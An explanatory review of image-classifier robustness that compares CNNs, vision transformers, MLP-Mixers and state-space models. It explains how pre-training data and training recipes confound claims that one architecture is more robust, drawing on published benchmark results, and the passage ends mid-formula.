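# Architecture, pre-training and the intrinsic robustness of image models

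## Architectures, inductive bias and the kinds of robustness

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a probability for each of a set of classes. Its architecture consists of its layers, their connections and the operation each layer performs, and stays fixed during training. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside those operations. Most research uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier that does well on ordinary ImageNet test photographs often fails when someone adds noise, alters pixels on purpose or replaces the photograph with a drawing. Architectures differ in how badly they fail, but their training data and procedures usually differ too.

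### Four ways to process an image

Every modern image model has to combine features at each location and move information between locations. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes the main families of architectures in these terms. The families differ mostly in how they move information between locations.

Each layer of a convolutional network (CNN) slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it. The output at each point therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood (locality), and the layer uses the same weights at every position (weight sharing). Weight sharing makes the operation translation equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts, the feature map shifts with it. Most CNNs also shrink the map as they get deeper, so later units depend on larger regions of the image. The usual baseline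 is ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN with shortcut connections between layers.

The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, drops most of this. Its stem (the first layers, which turn pixels into features) cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. One linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned position embedding that marks where the patch came from. Self-attention layers then mix the patches. From each patch vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and outputs

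$$\mathrm{SA} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)v,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each patch receives a weighted average of the values of all patches, with weights that depend on the image itself, so information can cross the whole picture in the first layer. Between attention layers, a small two-layer network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) processes each patch separately.

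In a vision transformer (ViT), only the MLP layers are local and translation equivariant. The position embeddings start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn it. Training can give the network spatial biases that its architecture lacks. In trained ViTs, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches had similar position embeddings and that some early attention heads worked over short distances, while others spanned most of the image.

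The MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention. It arranges the image as a table $X$ with a row for each of $S$ patches and a column for each of $C$ feature channels, and alternates two MLPs:

$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}\big), \quad i = 1,\dots,C$$

$$Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(U)_{j,*}\big), \quad j = 1,\dots,S$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and LayerNorm rescales the features. The first line mixes patches within one channel, and the second mixes channels within one patch. Mixing is global, as in a ViT, but the mixing weights are the same for every image after training. The Mixer needs no position embeddings because $W_1$ has separate weights for each patch position.

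Visual state-space models read the image as a sequence. They start from a pair of equations for a signal $u(t)$, a hidden state $h(t)$ and an output $y(t)$:

$$h'(t) = Ah(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Ch(t) + Du(t).$$

In discrete form, the layer processes the patches one at a time, updating a fixed-size hidden state and computing each output from it. Newer "selective" versions let the weights depend on the input. Because an image has no natural reading order, *VMamba* (2024) scans the patches along four routes and merges the results. Every patch can then receive information from the whole image, though only through the compressed state. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of patches, whereas for attention it grows quadratically.

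This design builds in a scan order. Two patches that touch in the picture may sit far apart in the sequence, and *Partial Ring Scan* (2026) points out that rotating the picture disrupts adjacency along fixed scan routes. *Can Graphs Help Vision SSMs See Better?* (2026) surveys the scans researchers have tried, including continuous, windowed and space-filling ones. The architecture families also overlap more than their labels suggest, as the final, faster version of *VMamba* includes convolution layers.

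### Inductive bias, pre-training and recipe

Locality and weight sharing are examples of inductive bias, a model's preference for some solutions over others before it sees any data. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) lists the learning algorithm, as well as the architecture, as a source of this bias. A model can also do without a particular bias. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removed locality altogether by feeding a transformer individual pixels, and got better results than baselines that had it.

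Inductive bias matters most when data are scarce. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs and ResNets with the same settings on subsets of JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million labelled images. A base-size ViT with 32-pixel patches did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. The Mixer shows a similar pattern. When Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a base-size Mixer on ImageNet alone, it reached 76.4% accuracy, 3 points below the matching ViT, although both fitted the training images about equally well. After pre-training on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer came within 0.3 points of the largest ViT.

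Pre-training is an earlier training phase, often on other data, that produces the starting weights for the final task. Fine-tuning then adapts those weights to that task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, pre-trained a large ViT with 307 million weights and 16-pixel patches on JFT-300M. They made 7 or 14 passes over the data, using the Adam optimizer, batches of 4,096 images and a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.1. To fine-tune the model, they replaced the output layer with one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained for another 20,000 steps with a different optimizer and batches of 512. The choices of optimizer, schedule, training length, augmentation and regularization make up the training recipe.

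That model reached 87.76% on ImageNet. The same architecture reached 85.30% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a public set of 14 million images. The 2.5-point difference may not come from the data alone, because the training recipe also differed. The ImageNet-21k runs lasted 30 or 90 passes over the data and used a weight decay of 0.03 and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Each released model combines one architecture with one pre-training history and one recipe.

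### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst perturbation within a size limit. For an image $x$, the permitted perturbed images form a ball,

$$\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon,p) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The choice of $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change to an image. With $p=2$, the size is the Euclidean length of the change. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any colour value of any pixel, so $\epsilon = 4/255$ lets each value move by at most 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

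Nobody can search the whole ball, so testers rely on attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the ball whenever it leaves. AutoAttack, a standard test suite, combines four attacks, not all of which need access to the model's internals. Weak attacks overstate robustness by different amounts for different architectures. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues compared models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and found that ResNets withstood FGSM better than ViTs but PGD worse.

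Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. It seeks weights $\theta$ that solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon,p)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds a damaging perturbation for the current weights, usually with PGD or a variant, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the perturbed image. With ten inner steps, a common choice, training takes about ten times as much compute, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). TRADES, a popular variant of this training, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty when predictions on the clean and perturbed versions differ.

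### Corruption robustness

Corruption robustness concerns noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion that no adversary has chosen. It is an average over corruptions, where adversarial robustness is a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruptions at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption $c$, they add up the error rates $E$ over the severities $s$ and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early CNN:

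$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean of this figure over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

ResNet-50 also makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so that improvement is not necessarily progress in robustness. When Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a relative version of mCE, which subtracts clean error, they found negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet. Published mCE figures are not always comparable. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) called transformers "inherently more robust". They used only severities 2 and 5 and did not divide by AlexNet's error, which gave ResNet-50 a score of 65.54.

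### Natural distribution shift

A natural distribution shift comes from how people made or collected the images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the term only for shifts in unmodified images and call all other shifts synthetic. The first three of the four test sets below are natural in this sense.

- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, measured a ResNet-50 error of 63.9% on it, against 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same classes.
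- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 misclassified them. People get about 90% right. The selection may make the set harder for ResNets by design, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues warn, which is awkward for a comparison of ResNets with anything else.
- ImageNet-Sketch has over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all ImageNet classes, by the count in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).
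- Stylized-ImageNet passes ImageNet photographs through artistic filters that destroy texture and leave shape, so it is a synthetic test.

Researchers disagree about whether one kind of robustness carries over to another. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues replied with a counterexample in which two augmentation methods that distort the training images cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Yet the augmentations they tried did little to reduce error on photographs of shopfronts in a country absent from the training set. Both results seem right for the shifts they cover, and calling a model "robust" is not very informative without naming the test set.

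### Effective robustness

Differences in clean accuracy confound comparisons on natural shifts, as they do on ImageNet-C. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted one, and another that scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first.

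Their remedy is effective robustness. They plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for 78 models trained on ImageNet with no special robustness measures, and fitted a line (on rescaled axes) that gives the expected shifted accuracy $\beta$ for any clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is what remains:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

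Suppose the line predicts 0.68 for a model with clean accuracy 0.80, and 0.78 for one with 0.90. The first model then has an effective robustness of $0.75 - 0.68 = +0.07$, and the second $0.76 - 0.78 = -0.02$.

An intervention can give a model positive effective robustness and still make it less accurate on the shifted data. On a test that takes the hardest frame from short video clips, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the robustness-trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the plain ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative to the same model without the intervention relative robustness, and they ask for gains in both effective and relative robustness.

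### What "intrinsic" means

Intrinsic robustness here means the robustness an architecture contributes when data, training and compute are held fixed and the model has not trained on the test perturbations. It can be any of the three kinds above.

The phrase has an older technical meaning, from Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For a family of classifiers $\mathcal{F}$ and the true labelling $f^*$, they define it as

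$$\mathrm{Rob}_\epsilon(\mathcal{F},f^*) = 1 - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathrm{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(f,f^*),$$

where AdvRisk is the probability that the ball around a random image contains a point the classifier gets wrong. Their $\mathcal{F}$ is every classifier with at least some set rate of ordinary error. Any such classifier has a region of mistakes, and an adversary succeeds on every image within $\epsilon$ of it. If the data are tightly concentrated, even the best-placed region lies close to a large share of images, and no classifier can be very robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they estimated that at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the adversarial error could be as low as 29.21%. A leading adversarially trained model had 52.96%.

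Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that this calculation ignores the labels. The best-placed region of mistakes may lie deep inside one class, where no trained classifier would err. They required the region to contain images whose labels people find ambiguous. For classifiers with at least 8% clean error, this lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best model of the time reached 66%. These ceilings are properties of the data, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise describes datasets as having low intrinsic robustness. Since $\mathcal{F}$ includes classifiers of every design, the ceiling does not show whether a CNN or a ViT comes closer to it.

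How well an architecture responds to adversarial training is a different property from how robust it is without that training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* adversarially fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six datasets and found that CNNs with supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best. This ranking need not hold for networks that have not been adversarially trained. Such networks also need weaker test attacks because they are so easy to fool, so *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reduced the attack budget to $0.5/255$, compared with $4/255$ for the adversarially trained networks.

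## Why comparing released models confuses architecture with pre-training

Suppose a public ViT withstands noise better than a public ResNet. Its architecture may be the reason, but so may the extra images it trained on, or a longer training run with heavier augmentation. Comparing the two models measures only the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

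### Splitting the gap between two models

Let $R(a,d,r)$ be the robustness, on some fixed test, of architecture $a$ after training on data $d$ with recipe $r$. Take a released transformer $T$ with its data $d_T$ and recipe $r_T$, and a released CNN $C$ with $d_C$ and $r_C$. The gap between them is

$$\Delta = R(T,d_T,r_T) - R(C,d_C,r_C).$$

Now add and subtract $R(T,d_C,r_C)$, the robustness the transformer would have had with the CNN's data and recipe:

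$$\Delta = \underbrace{R(T,d_C,r_C) - R(C,d_C,r_C)}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{R(T,d_T,r_T) - R(T,d_C,r_C)}_{\text{data and recipe}}.$$

One could just as well add and subtract $R(C,d_T,r_T)$, the robustness of the CNN with the transformer's training:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{R(T,d_T,r_T) - R(C,d_T,r_T)}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{R(C,d_T,r_T) - R(C,d_C,r_C)}_{\text{data and recipe}}.$$

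Both equations are exact, but their architecture terms can differ. The difference is the interaction:

$$I = \big[R(T,d_T,r_T) - R(C,d_T,r_T)\big] - \big[R(T,d_C,r_C) - R(C,d_C,r_C)\big].$$

If $I=0$, the transformer has the same advantage or disadvantage under either training setup, so there is a single architecture effect. Otherwise, the effect depends on which data and training recipe we hold fixed. Each way of dividing the gap between architecture and pre-training also requires a model that often doesn't exist, such as a ResNet trained exactly as the ViT was.

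Occasionally all four models do exist. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, and Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. The two have almost the same number of weights (88 and 87 million). Each comes in a version trained on ImageNet alone and a version pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

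| Test set | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained | Swin-B, ImageNet only | Swin-B, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 83.73 | 85.53 | 83.08 | 84.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.72 | 62.46 | 47.20 | 59.81 |
| ImageNet-A | 35.79 | 52.63 | 34.39 | 49.88 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.27 | 48.62 | 32.62 | 45.43 |

The pre-trained Swin-B beats the ImageNet-only ConvNeXt-B by 8.09 points on ImageNet-R, and pre-training accounts for more than the whole lead. When both models are trained only on ImageNet, Swin-B scores 4.52 points lower than ConvNeXt-B, and pre-training raises Swin-B's score by 12.61 points. When both are pre-trained, Swin-B scores 2.65 points lower, and pre-training raises ConvNeXt-B's score by 10.74 points. If only the pre-trained Swin-B and the ImageNet-only ConvNeXt-B were public, readers could wrongly attribute Swin-B's lead to attention.

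The interaction here is 1.87 points, which is small compared with the effect of pre-training but large compared with the effect of architecture. Across the three shifted test sets, pre-training adds 10 to 17 points and switching from Swin-B to ConvNeXt-B adds 1 to 6. Even the gains from switching models don't isolate the effect of architecture. Pinto and colleagues note that ConvNeXt's training recipe is very close to those of transformers, but it is not identical, and each cell of the table comes from a single set of trained weights.

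Separating data from recipe complicates the comparison further. The architecture effect can then be measured in four settings, one for each pairing of the two datasets with the two recipes, and some of these settings may be unusable. According to Pinto and colleagues, public collections often lack ImageNet-only weights because some of these architectures do poorly when trained from scratch on ImageNet.

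### What varies along with the architecture

Any choice that affects robustness and tends to differ between families of models can pass for an architecture effect. These are the main ones.

- Amount and kind of data. Besides adding images, a larger dataset may contain pictures that resemble the shifted test set. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 public models. They compared 25 supervised models with counterparts that started from weights learned without labels. On sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar renderings, the supervised models kept on average 58% of their clean accuracy and the counterparts 73%, which the researchers put down partly to larger pre-training datasets.
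- Labels or captions. Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn to match images with their captions. In 24 comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, these models had lower clean accuracy than supervised models with corresponding backbones (74% against 81%) but lost nothing on the unfamiliar renderings, where the supervised models kept 56%.
- Length of training. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (by Gavrikov and Keuper) includes three ResNet-50s trained with MoCo v3, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Going from 100 to 1,000 passes over the data raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 37.75% to 43.53%. Clean accuracy rose by nearly as much.
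- Augmentation. In the same study, a pair of augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, took a ResNet-50 from 41.12% to 59.53% on ImageNet-C, with slightly lower clean accuracy.
- Model size. Counting weights is the usual way to match sizes, but it can mislead. The large ViT has about 305 million weights whether its patches are 16 or 32 pixels wide, yet Pinto and colleagues put its computation at about 61 billion operations per image with the smaller patches and 15 billion with the larger ones.
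- Input resolution. Pinto and colleagues also tested versions fine-tuned on images of 384 by 384 pixels instead of 224 by 224. The large ViT rose from 46.36% to 63.07% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-Sketch the base-size ViT fell from 18.33% to 14.54%.
- Preprocessing at test time. The way a tester resizes, crops and normalizes an image changes the result even though the weights stay the same.

Preprocessing alone can change how models rank. Pinto and colleagues tested every model with the standard ImageNet procedure (resize to 256 pixels, then crop the central 224), then repeated the tests without retraining, using the settings that timm, a public library of image models, recommends for each model. The scores of ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin barely changed, but those of the ResNets from Google's Big Transfer project (BiT) changed a lot. On ImageNet-A, the smallest BiT model rose from 10.97% to 26.89%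 and overtook the base-size ViT, which scored 23.31%. The largest rose from 30.84% to 58.52%, within half a point of the large Swin.

ImageNet-C images come already cropped. Some earlier studies resized and cropped them again, which loses detail, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* warns that the resulting scores are not comparable with those from correct preprocessing. A table that combines robustness figures from several papers can therefore show differences caused by preprocessing rather than by the models.

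### How the 2021 claims arose

Within about a year of the ViT's introduction, researchers had reached a near-consensus that transformers were more robust than CNNs. According to Pinto and colleagues, the literature credited transformers with better-calibrated confidence, smaller drops in performance under distribution shift and better detection of unfamiliar inputs. The usual explanation was that self-attention connects all parts of an image. The studies behind this view varied considerably in how much they controlled for other differences between the models.

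Bhojanapalli and colleagues controlled for pre-training data by comparing ViTs and ResNets in three groups, pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images in their version) or JFT-300M. All the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet. With ImageNet alone, the ViTs did worse than ResNets of comparable size on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and making the ViTs larger did not help. With ImageNet-21k, most ViTs did better than the ResNets on corruptions, and with JFT-300M their lead grew. On ImageNet-A, the ViTs overtook the ResNets only with JFT-300M. Changing the pre-training data could therefore reverse the ranking of the two architectures, and transformers were more robust only for some combinations of pre-training data and test set.

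Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran eight steps of PGD on 1,000 images, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Among models trained only on ImageNet, ViTs withstood this attack considerably better than ResNets of equivalent size, even though this was the setting in which ViTs had looked worst on corruptions. They also rotated and shifted the images. ViTs with 16-pixel patches coped about as well as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel patches did worse, so here too robustness depended on a choice within one family, in this case the patch size of the ViT.

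Even the effect of model size depended on the pre-training data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that robustness improved faster with size in ViTs than in ResNets when the models were pre-trained on JFT-300M, but not when they were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

Their design did not match the training recipes. The ViT weights came from the team that introduced the ViT and the ResNet weights from the Big Transfer team, so each architecture was trained according to its own team's choices. The model sizes did not match exactly either. The ViTs had 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and the five ResNets ranged from 23 to 965 million. They concluded that ViTs with enough pre-training data are "at least as robust" as ResNets, which is a narrower claim than the slogan that followed.

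Other studies had weaker controls. Morrison and colleagues compared transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with CNNs trained from scratch on ImageNet, according to Pinto and colleagues. So $d_T$ and $d_C$ in the algebra above differed by a factor of about ten. Pinto and colleagues also report that *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2022) compared transformers only with very simple CNNs.

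Paul and Chen's *Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners* (2022) is one of the works Pinto and colleagues cite for the idea that global communication produces more robust features. It also reported a large gap between ViTs and BiT ResNets in detecting unfamiliar images, but the size of the gap depended partly on the choice of metric. The test mixes 2,000 images from classes outside ImageNet with 10,000 ordinary ones and measures whether the model is less certain about the unfamiliar images. A common score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on which class is treated as the target and how rare that class is. The smallest BiT ResNet scored 23.30 and the large ViT 64.58 when the unfamiliar images were the target, compared with 90.15 and 97.85 when the ordinary images were.

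Pinto and colleagues prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model is less certain about a random outsider than about a random ordinary image. It does not depend on which class is treated as the target or on the ratio of outsiders to ordinary images. By this measure the ResNet scored 65.17 and the ViT 90.60, so a real difference remained. But the ViT has 12 times as many weights, and the largest ConvNeXt, which has no attention, scored 90.04.

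### Four families with the same pre-training data

The main experiment by Pinto and colleagues covered 13 models: six BiT ResNets, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swins. All had pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The researchers deliberately left each model's own recipe in place, objecting that Bai and colleagues (2021), who had trained both families more alike, had handicapped the transformer by doing so. Their comparison therefore comes closer to

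$$\max_r R(T,d,r) - \max_r R(C,d,r),$$

the gap when each architecture has its best recipe. That is a sensible quantity for someone choosing a model. It equals the architecture effect under a fixed recipe only if one recipe happens to suit both, and a released recipe is merely the best one its developers found.

They first asked whether transformers avoid shortcuts. To test for "simplicity bias", they joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph and trained the models to tell two kinds of pair apart, for example a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half alone gave the answer. After three passes over the data, every model scored 100%. They then randomized one half at a time. With random photographs, accuracy stayed between 95.66% and 100%. With random digits, it fell to between 48.14% and 52.79%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. All 13 models had learned the digit and more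 or less ignored the photograph.

The large ViT was the only slight exception, with 52.79% and 95.66%. Attention maps showed that the base-size ViT focused on the digit in its later layers. These results are good evidence that attention does not prevent a network from taking an easy shortcut, but the test is of little use for ranking architectures because nearly every model scores the same.

The background test separated the models better. It measures reliance on backgrounds as the difference in accuracy between photographs given a background from another image of the same class and photographs given one from a random class. The gap was 2.93 to 3.56 points for the ConvNeXts, 4.00 and 4.34 for the ViTs, 4.47 and 4.52 for the Swins, and 4.52 to 7.00 for the BiT ResNets, so the smallest and largest gaps both belonged to CNNs. Attention probably doesn't explain why the transformers beat the small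 ResNets here, because the ConvNeXts, which don't use attention, beat those ResNets by more.

To test the effect of texture, the researchers used images that combine the shape of one class with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and measured how often a model named the class that supplied the shape. The large ViT was well ahead at 47.19%. The base-size ViT scored 30.78%, about the same as the smallest ConvNeXt (30.63%), and the two Swins were lowest at 26.95% and 30.08%. The BiT ResNets scored between 31.09% and 37.19%. The gap between the two ViTs is larger than the gap between any ResNet and any Swin.

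Results on natural shifts were similarly mixed at the top. These are accuracies in per cent for the largest model of each family, with standard preprocessing:

| Model | Weights (millions) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 936 | 30.84 | 47.57 | 35.08 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 61.11 | 66.01 | 52.67 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 47.08 | 61.54 | 45.96 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 59.52 | 64.24 | 48.87 |

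ConvNeXt-XL leads every column, but it is bigger than either transformer. On ImageNet-A, the large Swin beats the large ConvNeXt, which is almost the same size, by 59.52% to 58.23%. The order was different on other measures. The ViTs had the best-calibrated confidence on clean images, and the large Swin had the best on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner".

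The experiment refutes the claim that attention is necessary for the level of robustness the best transformers reach, since a network without attention can match them. It does not estimate how much attention contributes when everything else is equal. The gap between BiT and ConvNeXt, both convolutional and both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, reflects a newer recipe as well as a newer design, and Pinto and colleagues say that too many variables are involved to tell which one matters.

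The two ViTs may also differ in more than size. Moving from the base to the large model added 18 points on ImageNet-R for ViT, but only about 2 for ConvNeXt and 5 for Swin. A weaker training recipe for the base-size ViT would explain this, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

### One architecture trained in 48 ways

The converse experiment holds the architecture and the data fixed and changes only the training. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* does this with 48 ResNet-50s, none of which trained on images from outside ImageNet. It excludes models with even small modifications, such as a different activation function. The training methods include the original recipe, modern recipes, augmentation, stylized images, learning without labels and adversarial training. The study ran the same tests on all the models, using the same computer system.

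The spread is enormous. Accuracy ran from 28.8% to 59.5% on ImageNet-C, from 0.03% to 16.7% on ImageNet-A, and from 12.3% to 66.4% under a weak PGD attack. A few of the models show how the scores move:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet (clean) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.15 | 41.12 | 0.03 | 36.16 | 18.39 |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.34 | 50.02 | 16.73 | 41.62 | 39.90 |
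| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.80 | 59.53 | 3.85 | 46.79 | 40.40 |
| DINO (learning without labels) | 75.28 | 39.61 | 5.15 | 30.17 | 13.26 |
| Mild adversarial training | 72.04 | 38.82 | 2.20 | 40.96 | 66.39 |

The torchvision row is the most relevant to comparisons of released models, because torchvision is a standard software library and someone who downloads "a ResNet-50" may get a model trained with either its older or its newer recipe. The newer recipe is a general update aimed at accuracy. It more than doubles accuracy under the attack and adds 9 points on ImageNet-C. The jump on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret, since that test set consists of photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong.

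Many of these 48 models come from methods designed to improve robustness, and adversarial training uses the same kind of perturbation as the PGD test. The full range therefore overstates how far two typical recipes would differ. It still shows that a low score from one released ResNet-50 is weak evidence of what the architecture can do.

The study also bears on the popular view that reliance on texture explains the supposed weakness of CNNs. When an image's shape and texture indicate different classes, either answer counts as correct, and shape bias is the fraction of correct answers that match the shape. People score about 0.96. The ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe scored 0.21, which fits the usual description of CNNs as texture-biased. But the same architecture scored 0.13 with one modern recipe and 0.81 after training on Stylized-ImageNet. Convolutional networks can evidently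 have a wide range of shape biases, depending on how they are trained.

More training data did not reliably change shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images had a shape bias of 0.21, the same as the baseline, despite better overall performance.

Shape bias did not predict robustness well either. Among all 48 models, a higher shape bias went with lower clean accuracy. Among the models without adversarial training, it correlated only with accuracy on drawings and other renditions, and that correlation was moderate. None of the other explanations tested, such as reliance on coarse or fine image detail, accounted for all the benchmarks. The paper reports that many correlations from earlier studies disappear once the architecture is fixed. Those studies had pooled different architectures, so architecture was the hidden variable here. A smaller set of ViT-B/16 models trained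 only on ImageNet gave results consistent with those for ResNet-50.

### Surveys and shared pre-training since 2025

A larger sample can average out the peculiarities of single models, but it can't remove a difference that runs through a whole family, such as newer training recipes for transformers. Hesse and colleagues tried to deal with this by selecting comparable models from their pool of 326. They dropped CNNs designed before 2020, took equal numbers of CNNs and transformers from each type of training, and required the numbers of weights to be within a million of each other. This left 46 CNNs and 46 transformers.

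Both groups averaged 81% clean accuracy. The transformers kept more of that accuracy than the CNNs under the ImageNet-C corruptions (69% against 62%) and on the unfamiliar renderings (62% against 54%), and both differences were statistically significant. The transformers also kept more accuracy under adversarial attack (20% against 11%), but that difference was not significant. Shape bias was nearly equal, at 0.29 for the CNNs and 0.32 for the transformers.

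This is better evidence for a transformer advantage than most of the 2021 comparisons, because the two families have equal clean accuracy and size, so neither can explain the gap. But models trained in the same broad way can still have different recipes, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they had less control here than in their other comparisons. An ordinary change of recipe can also produce a gap this large. On ImageNet-C, the original ResNet-50 in the Gavrikov and Keuper study keeps 54% of its clean accuracy and the newer torchvision version keeps 62%, a slightly bigger difference than the 7 points between the two families.

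Pre-training data had effects of similar size. In separate comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the share of accuracy that models kept under corruption from 67% to 71% for 14 CNNs and from 69% to 75% for 16 transformers. On unfamiliar renderings, the transformers gained 8 points and the CNNs none. The effect of pre-training therefore seems to depend on architecture, although the CNN changes were not statistically significant and the two sets of models were not matched to each other. Some of the pairs were also inexact, such as ResNet-50, which was compared with a BiT ResNet that another team had trained on more data.

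The choice of attack can also create or erase a difference. Under the study's FGSM and PGD attacks, models that started from self-supervised weights kept 24% of their accuracy, while those that started from supervised weights kept 16%. Under AutoAttack, both groups kept 7%. For models without adversarial training, a few points of apparent adversarial robustness may depend more on the attack than on the network.

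Hesse and colleagues also combined nine measures, including accuracy, robustness, calibration and size, into an overall score. The five highest-scoring models were three transformers and two CNNs, all trained with self-supervised or semi-supervised methods, so they were more alike in training than in architecture. The study's architecture comparisons don't include state-space models, so they don't show how those models would compare with CNNs and transformers of equal size and accuracy.

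Another way to reduce the confound is to compare architectures that one developer trained on the same data. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, used OpenAI's CLIP, which has ResNet and ViT versions trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. They paired ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50, and ViT-L/14 with the ResNet-50 variant RN50x64, treating the models in each pair as similar in size. The models in each pair therefore share the same training data and type of supervision, which was rare in the 2021 studies.

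Their measure works on the embedding, the vector that the model computes for an image, scaled to length 1. For an image $x$, they applied a perturbation $P$ at several strengths $k$ and looked for the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings:

$$\mathcal{R}_{dr} = \min_{c,\,r}\; r \quad \text{such that} \quad \|f(P(x,k)) - c\|_2 \le r \;\text{ for all } k.$$

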